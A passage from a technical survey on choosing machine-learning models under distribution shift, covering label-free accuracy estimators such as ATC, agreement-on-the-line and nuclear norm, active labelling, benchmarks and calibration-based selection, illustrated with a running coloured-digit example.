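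### How far source data can guide the choice

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured what happens to ordinary validation as overlap disappears. They used seven engineering datasets, with tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete or the output of a power plant. The models had to give an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time. For each task they built up to three kinds of test:

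- a random split of the data, with no shift;
- a soft shift, in which the target leans towards one end of a physical variable such as temperature but still overlaps with the source;
- a hard shift, in which the target lies beyond the source range, or the operating conditions change.

They tuned eight methods on source data alone and compared each method's improvement on the validation data with its improvement on the test data. They scored the intervals with a measure that rewards narrow ones and heavily penalizes those that miss the true value.

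| Test data | Rank correlation between the two improvements | Tuned model beats default settings |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Unweighted validation was about as useful under soft shift as under no shift. When the source and target distributions overlap well, weighting may therefore change the accuracy estimates without changing which model is chosen. Under hard shift, validation gains had no detectable relation to target gains, and the changes in target performance were large. For one method, the setting selected using source validation made the interval score 419% worse on a ship-engine task and 60% better on a building-heating task.

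The benchmark does not test weighted validation as a selection rule, but it includes a method that uses the same weights to build its intervals. That method abstains when the weighted source data cannot support a finite interval. On the five tasks where the target lay outside the source range, it abstained on an average of 98% of points. Better weights would not have solved the problem, which was a shortage of relevant examples. On six tasks with a soft shift, where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of points with them and 26% with estimated weights.

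One of their tasks resembles the digit example more closely. An air-quality sensor calibrated before December was used through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, yet the 95% intervals from two of the methods contained the true value only about 71% of the time. The cold season and the ageing of the sensor had changed which true value a given reading corresponded to.

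### Labels that are missing for a reason

In medicine, a patient's outcome is often known only if a doctor ordered a test. The labelled patients are then a biased sample even of the source hospital's patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend importance weighting to this case. Let π(x) be the probability that a source patient with features x has a label. Each labelled patient gets the weight w(x) / π(x). Suppose a type of patient is twice as common at the target hospital as at the source, so w(x) = 2, and doctors at the source tested a quarter of such patients, so π(x) = 1/4. Each labelled patient of that type then gets a weight of 8.

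Weights this large make a simple average unstable. Ulichney and Coston therefore train a second model to predict the first model's loss from a patient's features, and average its predictions over the target patients. They use the weighted labelled patients only to correct errors in those predictions. Besides the two conditions above, the method requires that testing depend only on recorded features and that every type of patient have some chance of being tested.

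They tried it on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States, with one hospital as the source and three with different patient populations as targets. They first simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true loss. Their estimator had the least bias at all three target hospitals, and its overall error was among the lowest, though at one hospital the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods. They couldn't measure bias or error in this way with real laboratory results, because the results of tests that doctors never ordered are unknown. In further simulations, every estimator became more biased as the relation between features and outcomes changed.

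The experiments evaluate one fixed model at a time. Selecting a model would mean applying the estimator to every candidate and comparing the results, which should not be expected to work in a case like the digit example.

### Buying a few target labels

A random sample of labelled target data makes these assumptions unnecessary. If a model's accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on n random examples has a standard error of √(a(1 − a) / n). At 80% accuracy, this is 4 percentage points for 100 labels and 1.3 points for 1,000. Choosing among many candidates takes more labels. With 100 labels, the Hoeffding bound used for in-domain validation guarantees only that, with 95% probability, the measured accuracies of ten candidates are all within 17 points of their true values. The bound is pessimistic, but it is a reason to remove weak candidates before collecting labels.

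Labelling only the inputs on which two models disagree reduces the number of labels needed, because inputs on which they give the same answer cannot help to choose between them. Earlier, separating two models that differ by 2 points and disagree on a fifth of inputs took about 2,000 random labels. In a two-class task, labelling only the disagreements gives the same confidence with about 400. In the digit example, the shape model is right on 96% of the target images on which the two models disagree, so with three such labels it would come out ahead more than 99% of the time.

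Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, extend this idea to large pools with an algorithm called MODEL SELECTOR. It needs only each model's predicted labels on the unlabelled target data, and works as follows:

1. Give every model the same probability of being the best.
2. For each unlabelled example, calculate how much its label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty (the entropy) about which model is best.
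3. Ask a person to label the example with the largest expected reduction.
4. Multiply the probability of each model that got it right by 1 − ε, and of each model that got it wrong by ε. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat until the labelling budget runs out, then choose the model with the highest accuracy on the labelled examples.

The parameter ε controls how strongly each label counts. With ε = 0.1, each label multiplies the odds favouring a model that gets it right over one that gets it wrong by 9, so three labels can produce odds of 729 to 1. Okanovic and colleagues found that such odds can be overconfident, and that larger values of ε often work better. They set ε without true labels, by running the procedure on artificial labels derived from the models' predictions. If most models in a pool followed colour, most of those artificial labels would be wrong on the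 target. The damage would be limited, because the final choice of model depends on real labels.

The tests of the algorithm covered 18 collections with more than 1,500 models in total. In the most favourable cases, it needed 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best model, and 72% fewer to find a model within 1 point of the best. A 94% saving would mean about 60 labels instead of 1,000.

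The labelled examples give a poor estimate of the chosen model's accuracy, because the algorithm looks for examples on which the models disagree. On such examples in the digit target, the shape model scores 96% and the colour model 4%, compared with 75% and 10% on all target images. Someone who also needs to know whether the chosen model is good enough to use should keep part of the labelling budget for a random sample.

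## Estimating accuracy without target labels

Sometimes even a few target labels are unavailable, for example because patients' outcomes take years to appear. Unlabelled target inputs are usually easier to get, and a selector can run every candidate model on them. Several methods use the resulting predictions and predicted probabilities to estimate each model's accuracy or to compute a score for ranking the models.

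### Estimating one model and ranking several

Model selection requires ranking several models on the same target, which is a different task from estimating a single model's accuracy. A method whose errors average only 2 points may rank the candidates almost at random if their accuracies lie within a point of each other. Overestimating every candidate's accuracy by the same 15 points, however, still produces a perfect ranking.

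In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 scores for estimating a fixed model's accuracy across test sets and for ranking different models on one target. One of them, class entropy, measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the classes. Across many altered or re-collected test sets, class entropy accounted for an average of 95% of the variation in a fixed CIFAR-10 network's accuracy. When used to rank models, its rank correlation with performance was 0.48 on ImageNet-V2 and −0.42 on iWildCam, where it tended to put the worse models first.

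Another score, thresholded confidence, ranked models on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. But it explained only 41% of the variation in a single ConvNeXt network's accuracy across corrupted versions of ImageNet. Anyone choosing a model therefore needs to know whether a reported success came from comparing different models or from testing one model on different datasets.

### Difference of confidences

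A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the largest of these. If the probabilities match how often the model is right, its average confidence on the target data equals its accuracy there. Models that meet this condition on training data are often overconfident on other data.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore use only the change in confidence:

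estimated target accuracy = validation accuracy − (average confidence on validation data − average confidence on target data)

This difference of confidences (DoC) cancels any overconfidence that stays the same on both datasets. It assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as confidence does. A second version relaxes that assumption by measuring how much confidence and accuracy change on several labelled shifts, such as blurred or noisy copies of the validation images, and fitting a regression line that predicts the change in accuracy from the change in confidence.

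Guillory and colleagues tested 12 types of ImageNet network on natural shifts, including sketches and video frames. Assuming no loss of accuracy gave accuracy estimates that were off by 23 points on average. Using average confidence reduced the error to 9.2 points, the simple difference to 7.2 and the regression version to 5.0. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a network had misclassified them, even the regression version was off by 39 points.

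Another approach measures how far the target's features lie from the training data's features. One such measure, the Fréchet distance, matched DoC on unfamiliar artificial corruptions, with an error of 3.9 points, but did worse than plain average confidence on natural shifts. A method that works well on artificial corruptions may therefore be of little use on a new hospital's images.

### Average thresholded confidence

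Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confident predictions instead of averaging the confidences. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled validation data.
2. Find the threshold that leaves exactly that share of validation examples above it.
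3. Report the share of target examples above the same threshold as the estimated target accuracy.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten validation images right, and its confidences on the two sets are these:

| | Confidence on each image | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.833 |
| Target | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52 | 0.744 |

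Eight validation images exceed a threshold of 0.70, matching the validation accuracy of 80%. These need not be the eight images the model got right, since only the totals have to match. Six target images exceed 0.70, so ATC estimates 60%. On the same data, average confidence gives 74.4% and DoC gives 80 − (83.3 − 74.4) = 71.1%. To choose among several models, a selector finds a threshold for each and picks the model with the highest estimate.

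Garg and colleagues compared the methods by fixing a model and varying the target. The table gives average errors in percentage points. Before applying the confidence-based methods, they rescaled each model's confidences on validation data. In this comparison, ATC uses the entropy of all the class probabilities instead of the largest probability.

| Training data and shift | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
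|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new images | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, new images | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Non-living objects, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Non-living objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last row, the target contains subtypes of each class that were absent from training. ATC still has the smallest error, but an error of 18 points is too large for most decisions.

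*Ranked from Within* (2024) applies the method beyond classifiers, to large multimodal models, which take both images and text. It sets the threshold on an existing labelled benchmark.

ATC can work despite some spurious features, and Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple task taken from Nagarajan and colleagues. In that task, one feature always predicts the label and a spurious one usually does. A classifier that uses both is less confident when they conflict, because they partly cancel. Suppose they conflict on 10% of validation examples, and the classifier gets 60% of those wrong and everything else right. The threshold is then set so that 6% of validation examples fall below it, all of them conflicting examples. If the features conflict on half of the target examples, 30% of target examples fall below the threshold, which is also the true error rate.

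The proof requires that the classifier give the stable feature some weight. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature is equally confident whether or not the two features conflict, so no threshold can separate those cases. The stable feature must also have the same distribution within each class in the source and target. If the target lacks the examples where this feature is clearest, ATC overestimates accuracy.

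### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use the predictions of several models together. Two models agree on an input when they predict the same class, which anyone can check without a label. Baek and colleagues plotted each pair's agreement on target data against its agreement on validation data, using the probit scale. When accuracy on the line held for their neural networks, the agreements also lay close to a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. The slope and intercept of the agreement line can therefore stand in for those of the accuracy line:

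1. For each pair of models, measure agreement on validation data and on unlabelled target data.
2. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
3. Estimate each model's target accuracy as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

Suppose that pairs of models that agree on 90% of validation images agree on 74% of target images, and pairs that agree on 95% of validation images agree on 84% of target images. These points lie on the invented line used earlier, with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.5. A model with 80% validation accuracy then has an estimated target accuracy of 60%.

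This procedure applies the same line to every candidate, so it ranks them exactly as in-domain validation does whenever the slope is positive. It also estimates how accurate the chosen model will be and provides a check on whether to trust the ranking. Baek and colleagues recommend choosing by validation accuracy when the agreements fit a line well.

A second version of the method can change the ranking, because it uses each model's own agreements on the target. For every pair of models f and g, it sets up the equation

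½[Φ⁻¹(OOD(f)) + Φ⁻¹(OOD(g))] = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × {½[Φ⁻¹(ID(f)) + Φ⁻¹(ID(g))] − Φ⁻¹(validation agreement)}

The left side contains the two unknown accuracies, and the selector can measure everything on the right. With at least three models, least squares gives an estimate of each model's accuracy. A model that agrees with the others less often than the line predicts gets a lower estimate.

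The table compares the fit of the two lines, and the average errors of this second version and of ATC, in points.

| Target | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Error, agreement method | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

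On the last two datasets, the agreements fit a line poorly. This is a correct sign that validation accuracy is an unreliable guide, but it does not show which model to choose instead. The method also depends on the kind of model, because the agreement line of random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers can have a different slope from their accuracy line.

A practitioner with only one model can use checkpoints from its training run as the pool. Baek and colleagues did this for a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet network, with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points. They also report a rank correlation of 0.995 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and suggest that such a measure could help with model selection. But that correlation was computed for one network across many corruptions, so it does not measure how well the method ranks different networks.

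### Adding the spread over classes

A model can be confident on every target input because it puts nearly all of them in one class. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, therefore look for predictions that are confident individually and varied as a whole. They arrange the probabilities in a matrix P, with one row for each of n target inputs and one column for each of k classes, and calculate its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The later paper by Deng, Tu and colleagues scales this as

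score = nuclear norm of P / √(min(n, k) × n)

If a two-class model is 90% confident on every input and assigns half the inputs to each class, the score is 0.90. If it assigns all of them to the same class, every row of the matrix is identical, so only one singular value is above zero and the score falls to 0.64, even though average confidence is still 0.90.

A related score is the entropy of the model's average prediction minus the average entropy of its individual predictions. It is high when the individual predictions are confident and together cover all the classes. A third option, confidence optimal transport, measures how far the model's predictions are from a reference mix of classes.

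All these scores can penalize a good model when most of the target data really belongs to one class. Deng, Tu and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer and versions of corrupted ImageNet with uneven class sizes. Scores that combine confidence and spread remained useful when the smallest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the largest, and became less reliable below that.

When the researchers ranked different models on the same target, the nuclear norm had the highest average correlation with performance, 0.88, compared with 0.76 for ATC. Most of its advantage came from harder datasets. On Camelyon17, the nuclear norm's correlation was 0.77 and ATC's was only 0.11, while the two were about equal on ImageNet's variants.

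### Why every method needs an assumption about the shift

Garg and colleagues prove that none of these methods can work for every shift. Even someone who knows the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave one possible relation p(y | x) between inputs and labels. Anyone who knew that relation could also write down the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

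The same data can give different accuracy estimates under different assumptions. For example, suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones at a clinic with equal numbers of each. Its accuracy there is 80%, and it flags 60% of all patients. At a new clinic, it flags only 36%.

- Under label shift, the model still flags 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The new clinic must then have 10% sick patients, and the model's accuracy is 72%.
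- Under covariate shift, a flagged patient is still sick 75% of the time and an unflagged one healthy 87.5% of the time. The model's accuracy is then 83%.

Both explanations fit the unlabelled data equally well. Someone choosing a model without knowing which explanation is correct could be wrong by 11 points, no matter how many patients the new clinic has.

In the digit example, the error is much larger. Suppose each model's confidence equals its accuracy on the pooled training domains, so the colour model is 85% confident on every image and the shape model is 75% confident. Nothing about the target images would lower either model's confidence, because the colours are as vivid and the digits as legible as before. Both models also still assign about half the images to each label.

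| Score on the target | Colour model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 85% | 75% |
| Difference of confidences | 85% | 75% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 85% | 75% |
| Agreement line | 66% | 44% |
| Nuclear norm | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| True accuracy | 10% | 75% |

Every method picks the colour model, with a regret of 65 points. ATC needs confidences that vary a little, so its row is calculated assuming tiny random differences between images.

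The agreement row assumes a pool with several models of each kind, each of which misreads its own feature on 1% of images. Two colour models agree on 98% of images both in training and on the target, and so do two shape models. A colour model and a shape model agree on about 67% of images in training and 31% on the target. All the pairs fall on two points, which a line fits perfectly, so the check passes even though choosing by validation accuracy is badly wrong. If every candidate used colour, agreement would be the same in training and on the target, and the method would estimate about 85% accuracy for models that score about 10%.

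A better formula would not help, because a second target could have exactly the same images but labels that follow colour 75% of the time and shape 10% of the time, which would make the colour model the right choice. A method that uses only source data and unlabelled target images must choose the same model for both targets, and on one of them that model will be 65 points less accurate than the other.

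### ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these methods, covering 10 methods, 29 target datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculates the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, which is the relevant measure for model selection. Some earlier studies compared only models with the same architecture, and most of their correlations exceeded 0.95. *ODP-Bench* ranks models with different architectures together, as a practitioner usually would.

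The table averages the reported correlations within the main types of shift. The remaining six datasets do not fit these types.

| Type of shift | Datasets | ATC | Agreement | Nuclear norm | Confidence difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruptions | 4 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Drawing or image style | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Way of collecting the data | 8 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
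| Camera location or viewpoint | 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Worst group under a spurious correlation | 3 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that current methods work on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. This is fair to most of the ten methods but understates how well the best ones work. They call a method effective on a dataset if its correlation exceeds 0.7. By that standard, ATC and agreement were each effective on 16 of the 25 natural datasets, and the nuclear norm on 5.

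The averages also hide large differences within a type. In the third row, agreement had a correlation of 0.996 on ImageNet-V2 but −0.64 on Camelyon17, and ATC had 0.99 and 0.30. In-domain validation also ranks models well on ImageNet-V2 and poorly on Camelyon17, so these methods often succeed where they are least needed. The ten methods do not include plain validation accuracy, so the correlations do not show how much unlabelled target data adds to it.

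Confidence differences performed poorly partly because *ODP-Bench* scores models by the change in confidence alone, whereas Guillory and colleagues' formula adds that change to validation accuracy. As a result, a poor model that is equally unsure on both datasets can outrank a much better one whose confidence drops slightly. When Deng, Tu and colleagues used the full formula on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, it ranked models with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.34 in *ODP-Bench*.

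Both studies used the same formula for the nuclear norm, but its correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was 0.94 in one and 0.26 in the other. ATC's correlation was 0.99 in both. The studies used different pools of models, and some training recipes may lower a model's confidence without lowering its accuracy. ATC adjusts for this by fitting a threshold to each model's validation accuracy, but the nuclear norm has no such correction. ATC is therefore the safer choice when candidates come from different training recipes.

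The last row of the table covers Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, for which the benchmark uses only the hardest group as the target. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair. Most blond people in the training data are women, and the target consists of blond men. Networks tend to misclassify these men with high confidence, much as the colour model does with digits.

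To test whether small or one-sided targets cause the failure, Yu, Li and colleagues ranked models on each class of PACS separately. The average correlation for five methods stayed between 0.64 and 0.79, so they attribute the failures to spurious correlations. But those five methods do not depend on the mix of classes, and for methods that do, the makeup of the target probably adds to the problem. In a target of blond men, for example, every image has the same correct label, so a perfect model would put them all in one class and get a lower score from any method that rewards predictions spread across classes. Confidence optimal transport, which compares the predicted mix of classes with the mix in the validation data, had correlations of −0.96 on Waterbirds, −0.92 on CelebA and −0.79 on CheXpert.

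### Choosing among models adapted to the target

Domain adaptation algorithms also use unlabelled target data to train the candidate models, for example by making source and target features similar or by encouraging confident predictions on the target. Users must still choose hyperparameters and a checkpoint, and researchers call the scores that guide these choices validators.

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tested 15 validators with six adaptation algorithms on 21 pairs of source and target domains. For each algorithm and pair, they trained models with ten hyperparameter settings and saved 20 checkpoints per setting, which gave 200 candidates. The table shows the average target accuracy of the candidates that some of the validators selected.

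| Validator | Target accuracy | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle selection | 69.9% | 0 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 66.3% | 3.6 |
| Accuracy on source validation data | 65.6% | 4.3 |
| Spread minus average entropy | 64.5% | 5.3 |
| Nuclear norm | 64.3% | 5.6 |
| Average entropy | 62.1% | 7.7 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 34.5% | 35.3 |

Adjusted mutual information measures how well two groupings of the same examples match, and the researchers use it to measure cluster quality. It beat source accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but it was 3.3 points better for one algorithm and 3.5 points worse for another.

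The regret is large compared with what adaptation gains. Unadapted models chosen by source accuracy reached 63.5% accuracy on the target. Adaptation raised this to 69.9% with oracle selection but only to 66.3% with the best validator, so imperfect selection lost more than half of the gain. With several other validators, the selected adapted model was less accurate than an unadapted one.

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave et al., 2022) also found that source accuracy can be hard to beat. It compared validators for an algorithm called minimum class confusion on 18 pairs of domains, using a weighted rank correlation. The correlation for source validation accuracy averaged 0.87 and never fell below 0.78, while the averages for versions of the nuclear norm were between 0.44 and 0.58. Algorithms of this kind train the model to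 make confident and distinct predictions on the target. Such predictions may then be a weaker sign of accuracy, because training can produce them in a model that is wrong.

### TopoGeoScore: no target data at all

A team that must choose a model before it has seen any target data can use only the labelled source data. Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, propose a score for this situation, based on how a network arranges validation examples internally. They compute it as follows:

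1. Take 100 validation examples from each class and record the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer.
2. Within each class, link two examples if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours.
3. Measure how complex the resulting network of links is overall, how regular it is locally, and how many loops and fragments it contains.
4. Combine these measures with weights that cannot be negative, and choose the checkpoint with the lowest score.

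Using only the source data, the researchers train the weights so that the score stays about the same when they rotate the points or add slight noise, and gets worse when they shuffle the labels or features.

In the main experiment, the candidates were 21 checkpoints from one CIFAR-10 training run. The score had a rank correlation of −0.945 with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 (lower scores are better) and selected the most accurate checkpoint. On corrupted images, its regret ranged from zero for the mildest corruptions to 0.4 points for the most severe. One of its components, the measure of overall complexity, selected the same checkpoints without any learned weights.

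These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because accuracy and the geometric measures both change during training. A score that only measured how long the network had trained could also correlate strongly with accuracy. The paper's CIFAR-10 tables compare the score with its own components and fixed combinations of them, but not with validation accuracy or with choosing the last checkpoint.

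Hazratian and colleagues did control for training progress in another experiment, on classifying scientific papers in a citation network. Two of their topological measures had correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 with accuracy on later papers, but these fell to −0.29 and 0.37 after controlling for the training epoch and validation accuracy. In a small test with five language models trained on MNLI, many of the measures tracked MNLI accuracy closely but tracked HANS accuracy less consistently.

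The researchers acknowledge that a source-only score cannot detect a shift when the source data contain no sign of it. The colour reversal in the digit example is such a shift.

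## Selecting by calibration across domains

A team with labelled data from several domains can compare a model's calibration across them. Wald and colleagues propose using this comparison to detect reliance on spurious features before any target data exist. It requires validation labels, the model's predicted probabilities and a record of which domain each example came from.

### Calibration in one domain and in several

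A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies with which the predicted events occur. For a binary classifier f that outputs the probability of label 1, every stated probability α must satisfy

E[Y | f(X) = α] = α

Calibration across domains requires the calibration equation to hold within each domain. This is stricter than calibration on pooled data, as we can see from a hypothetical example of two hospitals with 400 patients each.

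| Stated probability of illness | Patients per hospital | Ill at hospital A | Ill at hospital B | Ill overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between stated probability and actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

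ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |actual frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

At hospital A the ECE is ¼ × 0.05 + ¼ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.0375, and hospital B has the same value. On the pooled patients it is zero, because the errors at the two hospitals cancel. For classifiers, researchers often bin the confidence in the predicted class instead and compare it with accuracy.

### From calibration to stable features

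Wald and colleagues start from the case in the first row of the table. If 95% of patients given a predicted probability of 0.9 are ill at one hospital and 85% at another, the features behind that prediction relate differently to illness at the two hospitals, and the relation may change again at a third.

A lemma makes the link precise. A classifier is invariant if each stated probability corresponds to the same frequency in every training domain, whether or not that frequency equals the stated one. The lemma has two parts:

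- A classifier that is calibrated in every training domain is invariant.
- For an invariant classifier, there is a single function g of its outputs that makes it calibrated in every training domain, without raising its mean squared error in any of them.

Suppose a model assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to a group of patients, and 80% of that group are ill at every hospital. The model is overconfident but invariant, so g can correct it by replacing 0.9 with 0.8. No single function can correct the model in the table, because 0.9 would have to become 0.95 at one hospital and 0.85 at the other.

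Invariance across the training domains guarantees nothing about a new domain without further assumptions. Wald and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified problem with normally distributed features. The label y is 1 or −1. Given the label, the stable features have the same distribution in every domain, while the d spurious features have mean yμᵢ and covariance Σᵢ in domain i. A linear classifier converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. If it is calibrated in more than 2d training domains in general position, it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero, so it is also calibrated in every new domain of this kind.

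In the proof, the score in domain i has mean yMᵢ and variance Vᵢ, and the log-odds of the label y at score s are 2sMᵢ/Vᵢ plus a constant. A given score therefore corresponds to the same label probability in every domain only if Mᵢ/Vᵢ is the same in all of them. Each domain adds one equation that the weights must satisfy.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a weight of 1 to each of two features. One is stable, with mean y and variance 1, and the other is spurious. The two labels are equally common.

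| Domain | Spurious feature: mean when y = 1 | Its variance | M/V | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3/3 = 1 | 96% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4/3 | 99% |
| New | −2 | 1 | −1/2 | 24% |

This classifier can be perfectly calibrated in domains 1 and 2 and still fail in the new domain, where a classifier that used only the stable feature would score 84%. Adding domain 3 reveals the problem, because the classifier is miscalibrated there. If domain 3's variance were 3, M/V would again be 1 and the problem would stay hidden. The "general position" condition rules out such coincidences, which almost never occur when the domains' parameters vary freely.

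The required number of domains is a serious obstacle. The standard version of Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, which is enough for only one spurious feature. If the spurious features have independent noise of equal strength within each domain, d + 2 domains can be enough for d spurious features, but a neural network may use hundreds of them. The theorem also assumes a linear model, exact calibration and unlimited data. Its authors treat it more as motivation for their method than as a full justification of it.

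### The selection rule

The rule of Wald and colleagues works as follows:

1. Choose a minimum ID accuracy.
2. Recalibrate every candidate, for example with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from stated probabilities to observed frequencies.
3. Measure each candidate's accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, and discard those below the minimum.
4. Compute the ECE separately in each training domain, and pick the candidate with the lowest average.

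The second step follows from the lemma. Overconfidence that is the same in every domain is easy to repair and is not a sign that the model relies on a spurious feature, so it should not count against the model.

In the digit example, recalibration on the pooled domains gives the colour model a confidence of 85% on every image. It is right on 90% of images in domain A and 80% in domain B, so its ECE is 0.05 in each. The shape model is 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both domains. The table adds a third candidate, which always follows colour but is more confident when shape agrees (94%) than when shape disagrees (65%).

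| Candidate | ID accuracy | Average ECE | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 0.050 | 10% |
| Colour, with confidence adjusted for shape | 85% | 0.043 | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 0 | 75% |

With a minimum accuracy of 70%, the rule picks the shape model and has zero regret. With a minimum of 80%, it excludes the shape model and picks the third candidate, with a regret of 65 points. Setting the threshold well therefore requires knowing how much accuracy a model without the spurious feature would lose. Choosing the constant r₀ in the variation penalty of Ye and colleagues poses the same difficulty.

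The example also shows why small calibration errors matter. A model that is calibrated in several domains is calibrated on any linear combination of their distributions, even one with negative weights. The reversed target is eight times domain B minus seven times domain A, so colour matches the label on 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10% of its images. The shape model has no calibration error in A or B, so it has none on the target. The colour model's accuracy is 0.05 above its confidence in A and 0.05 below it in B. On the target, the gap is 8 × (−0.05) − 7 × 0.05 = −0.75 (10% accuracy and 85% confidence), fifteen times as large as in either domain.

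Like the variation penalty, the rule works only if the link between colour and the label differs between the training domains. Otherwise both models have an ECE of zero.

### Selection results on Colored MNIST

Wald and colleagues tested the idea on 300 networks trained on Colored MNIST with different hyperparameters. They trained 100 each with ERM, invariant risk minimization, and CLOvE, their own training method, which penalizes calibration error in each domain. Average ECE on held-out data from the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with OOD accuracy. They also tested the IRMv1 penalty, a practical stand-in for the condition behind invariant risk minimization that measures how strongly each domain's loss responds to rescaling the model's output. Its correlation with OOD accuracy was −0.59.

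They then applied the selection rule to the version with labels flipped with probability 0.25. The network with the best ID accuracy scored 85.4% on the training domains and 11.0% on the target. With a threshold below 75%, the rule selected a network with 65.0% target accuracy. Target accuracy fell sharply for thresholds above 75%, which is the highest accuracy a model using only shape can reach. Selecting by the IRMv1 penalty gave about equally good networks in this setting, except at high thresholds. It failed clearly in a version with labels flipped with probability 0.05.

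This is evidence for selecting by calibration, but the test favours the method because the feature that varies between the training domains is the one that reverses on the target. The correlation may also come partly from networks that had learned little. A constant prediction has an ECE near zero and scores 50% on this target, far above the colour model's 10%, so models that had learned nothing would strengthen the link between low ECE and high OOD accuracy.

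### Gains on WILDS come from changing the model

The same paper reports large improvements on WILDS, but those experiments alter models instead of choosing among them. The table shows results for networks originally trained with ERM, averaged over four seeds.

| Treatment | FMoW, worst region | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 66.7% |
| Recalibration on pooled validation data | 33.1% | 71.2% |
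| Recalibration that minimizes the worst domain's error | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Fine-tuning with CLOvE | 44.2% | 75.8% |

Recalibration can change a classifier's accuracy when it moves a prediction across the decision boundary. All three treatments also learned from validation examples that the untreated networks had not trained on, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. On Camelyon17, networks with lower average ECE tended to have higher OOD accuracy. That pattern includes the treated networks, so it does not show how well ECE would rank untreated networks alone.

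### A larger test on checkpoints

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, tested a related rule on 540 training runs, each with 51 saved checkpoints, across five training algorithms and three datasets. The rule keeps the checkpoints within 0.5 points of the run's best validation accuracy. It then measures their calibration error, computed class by class, and their negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log(probability given to the true label). It averages each measure over the training domains, rescales both to between 0 and 1, and picks the checkpoint for which the larger of the two rescaled values is smallest.

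The table compares the target accuracy of this rule with that of simpler ones.

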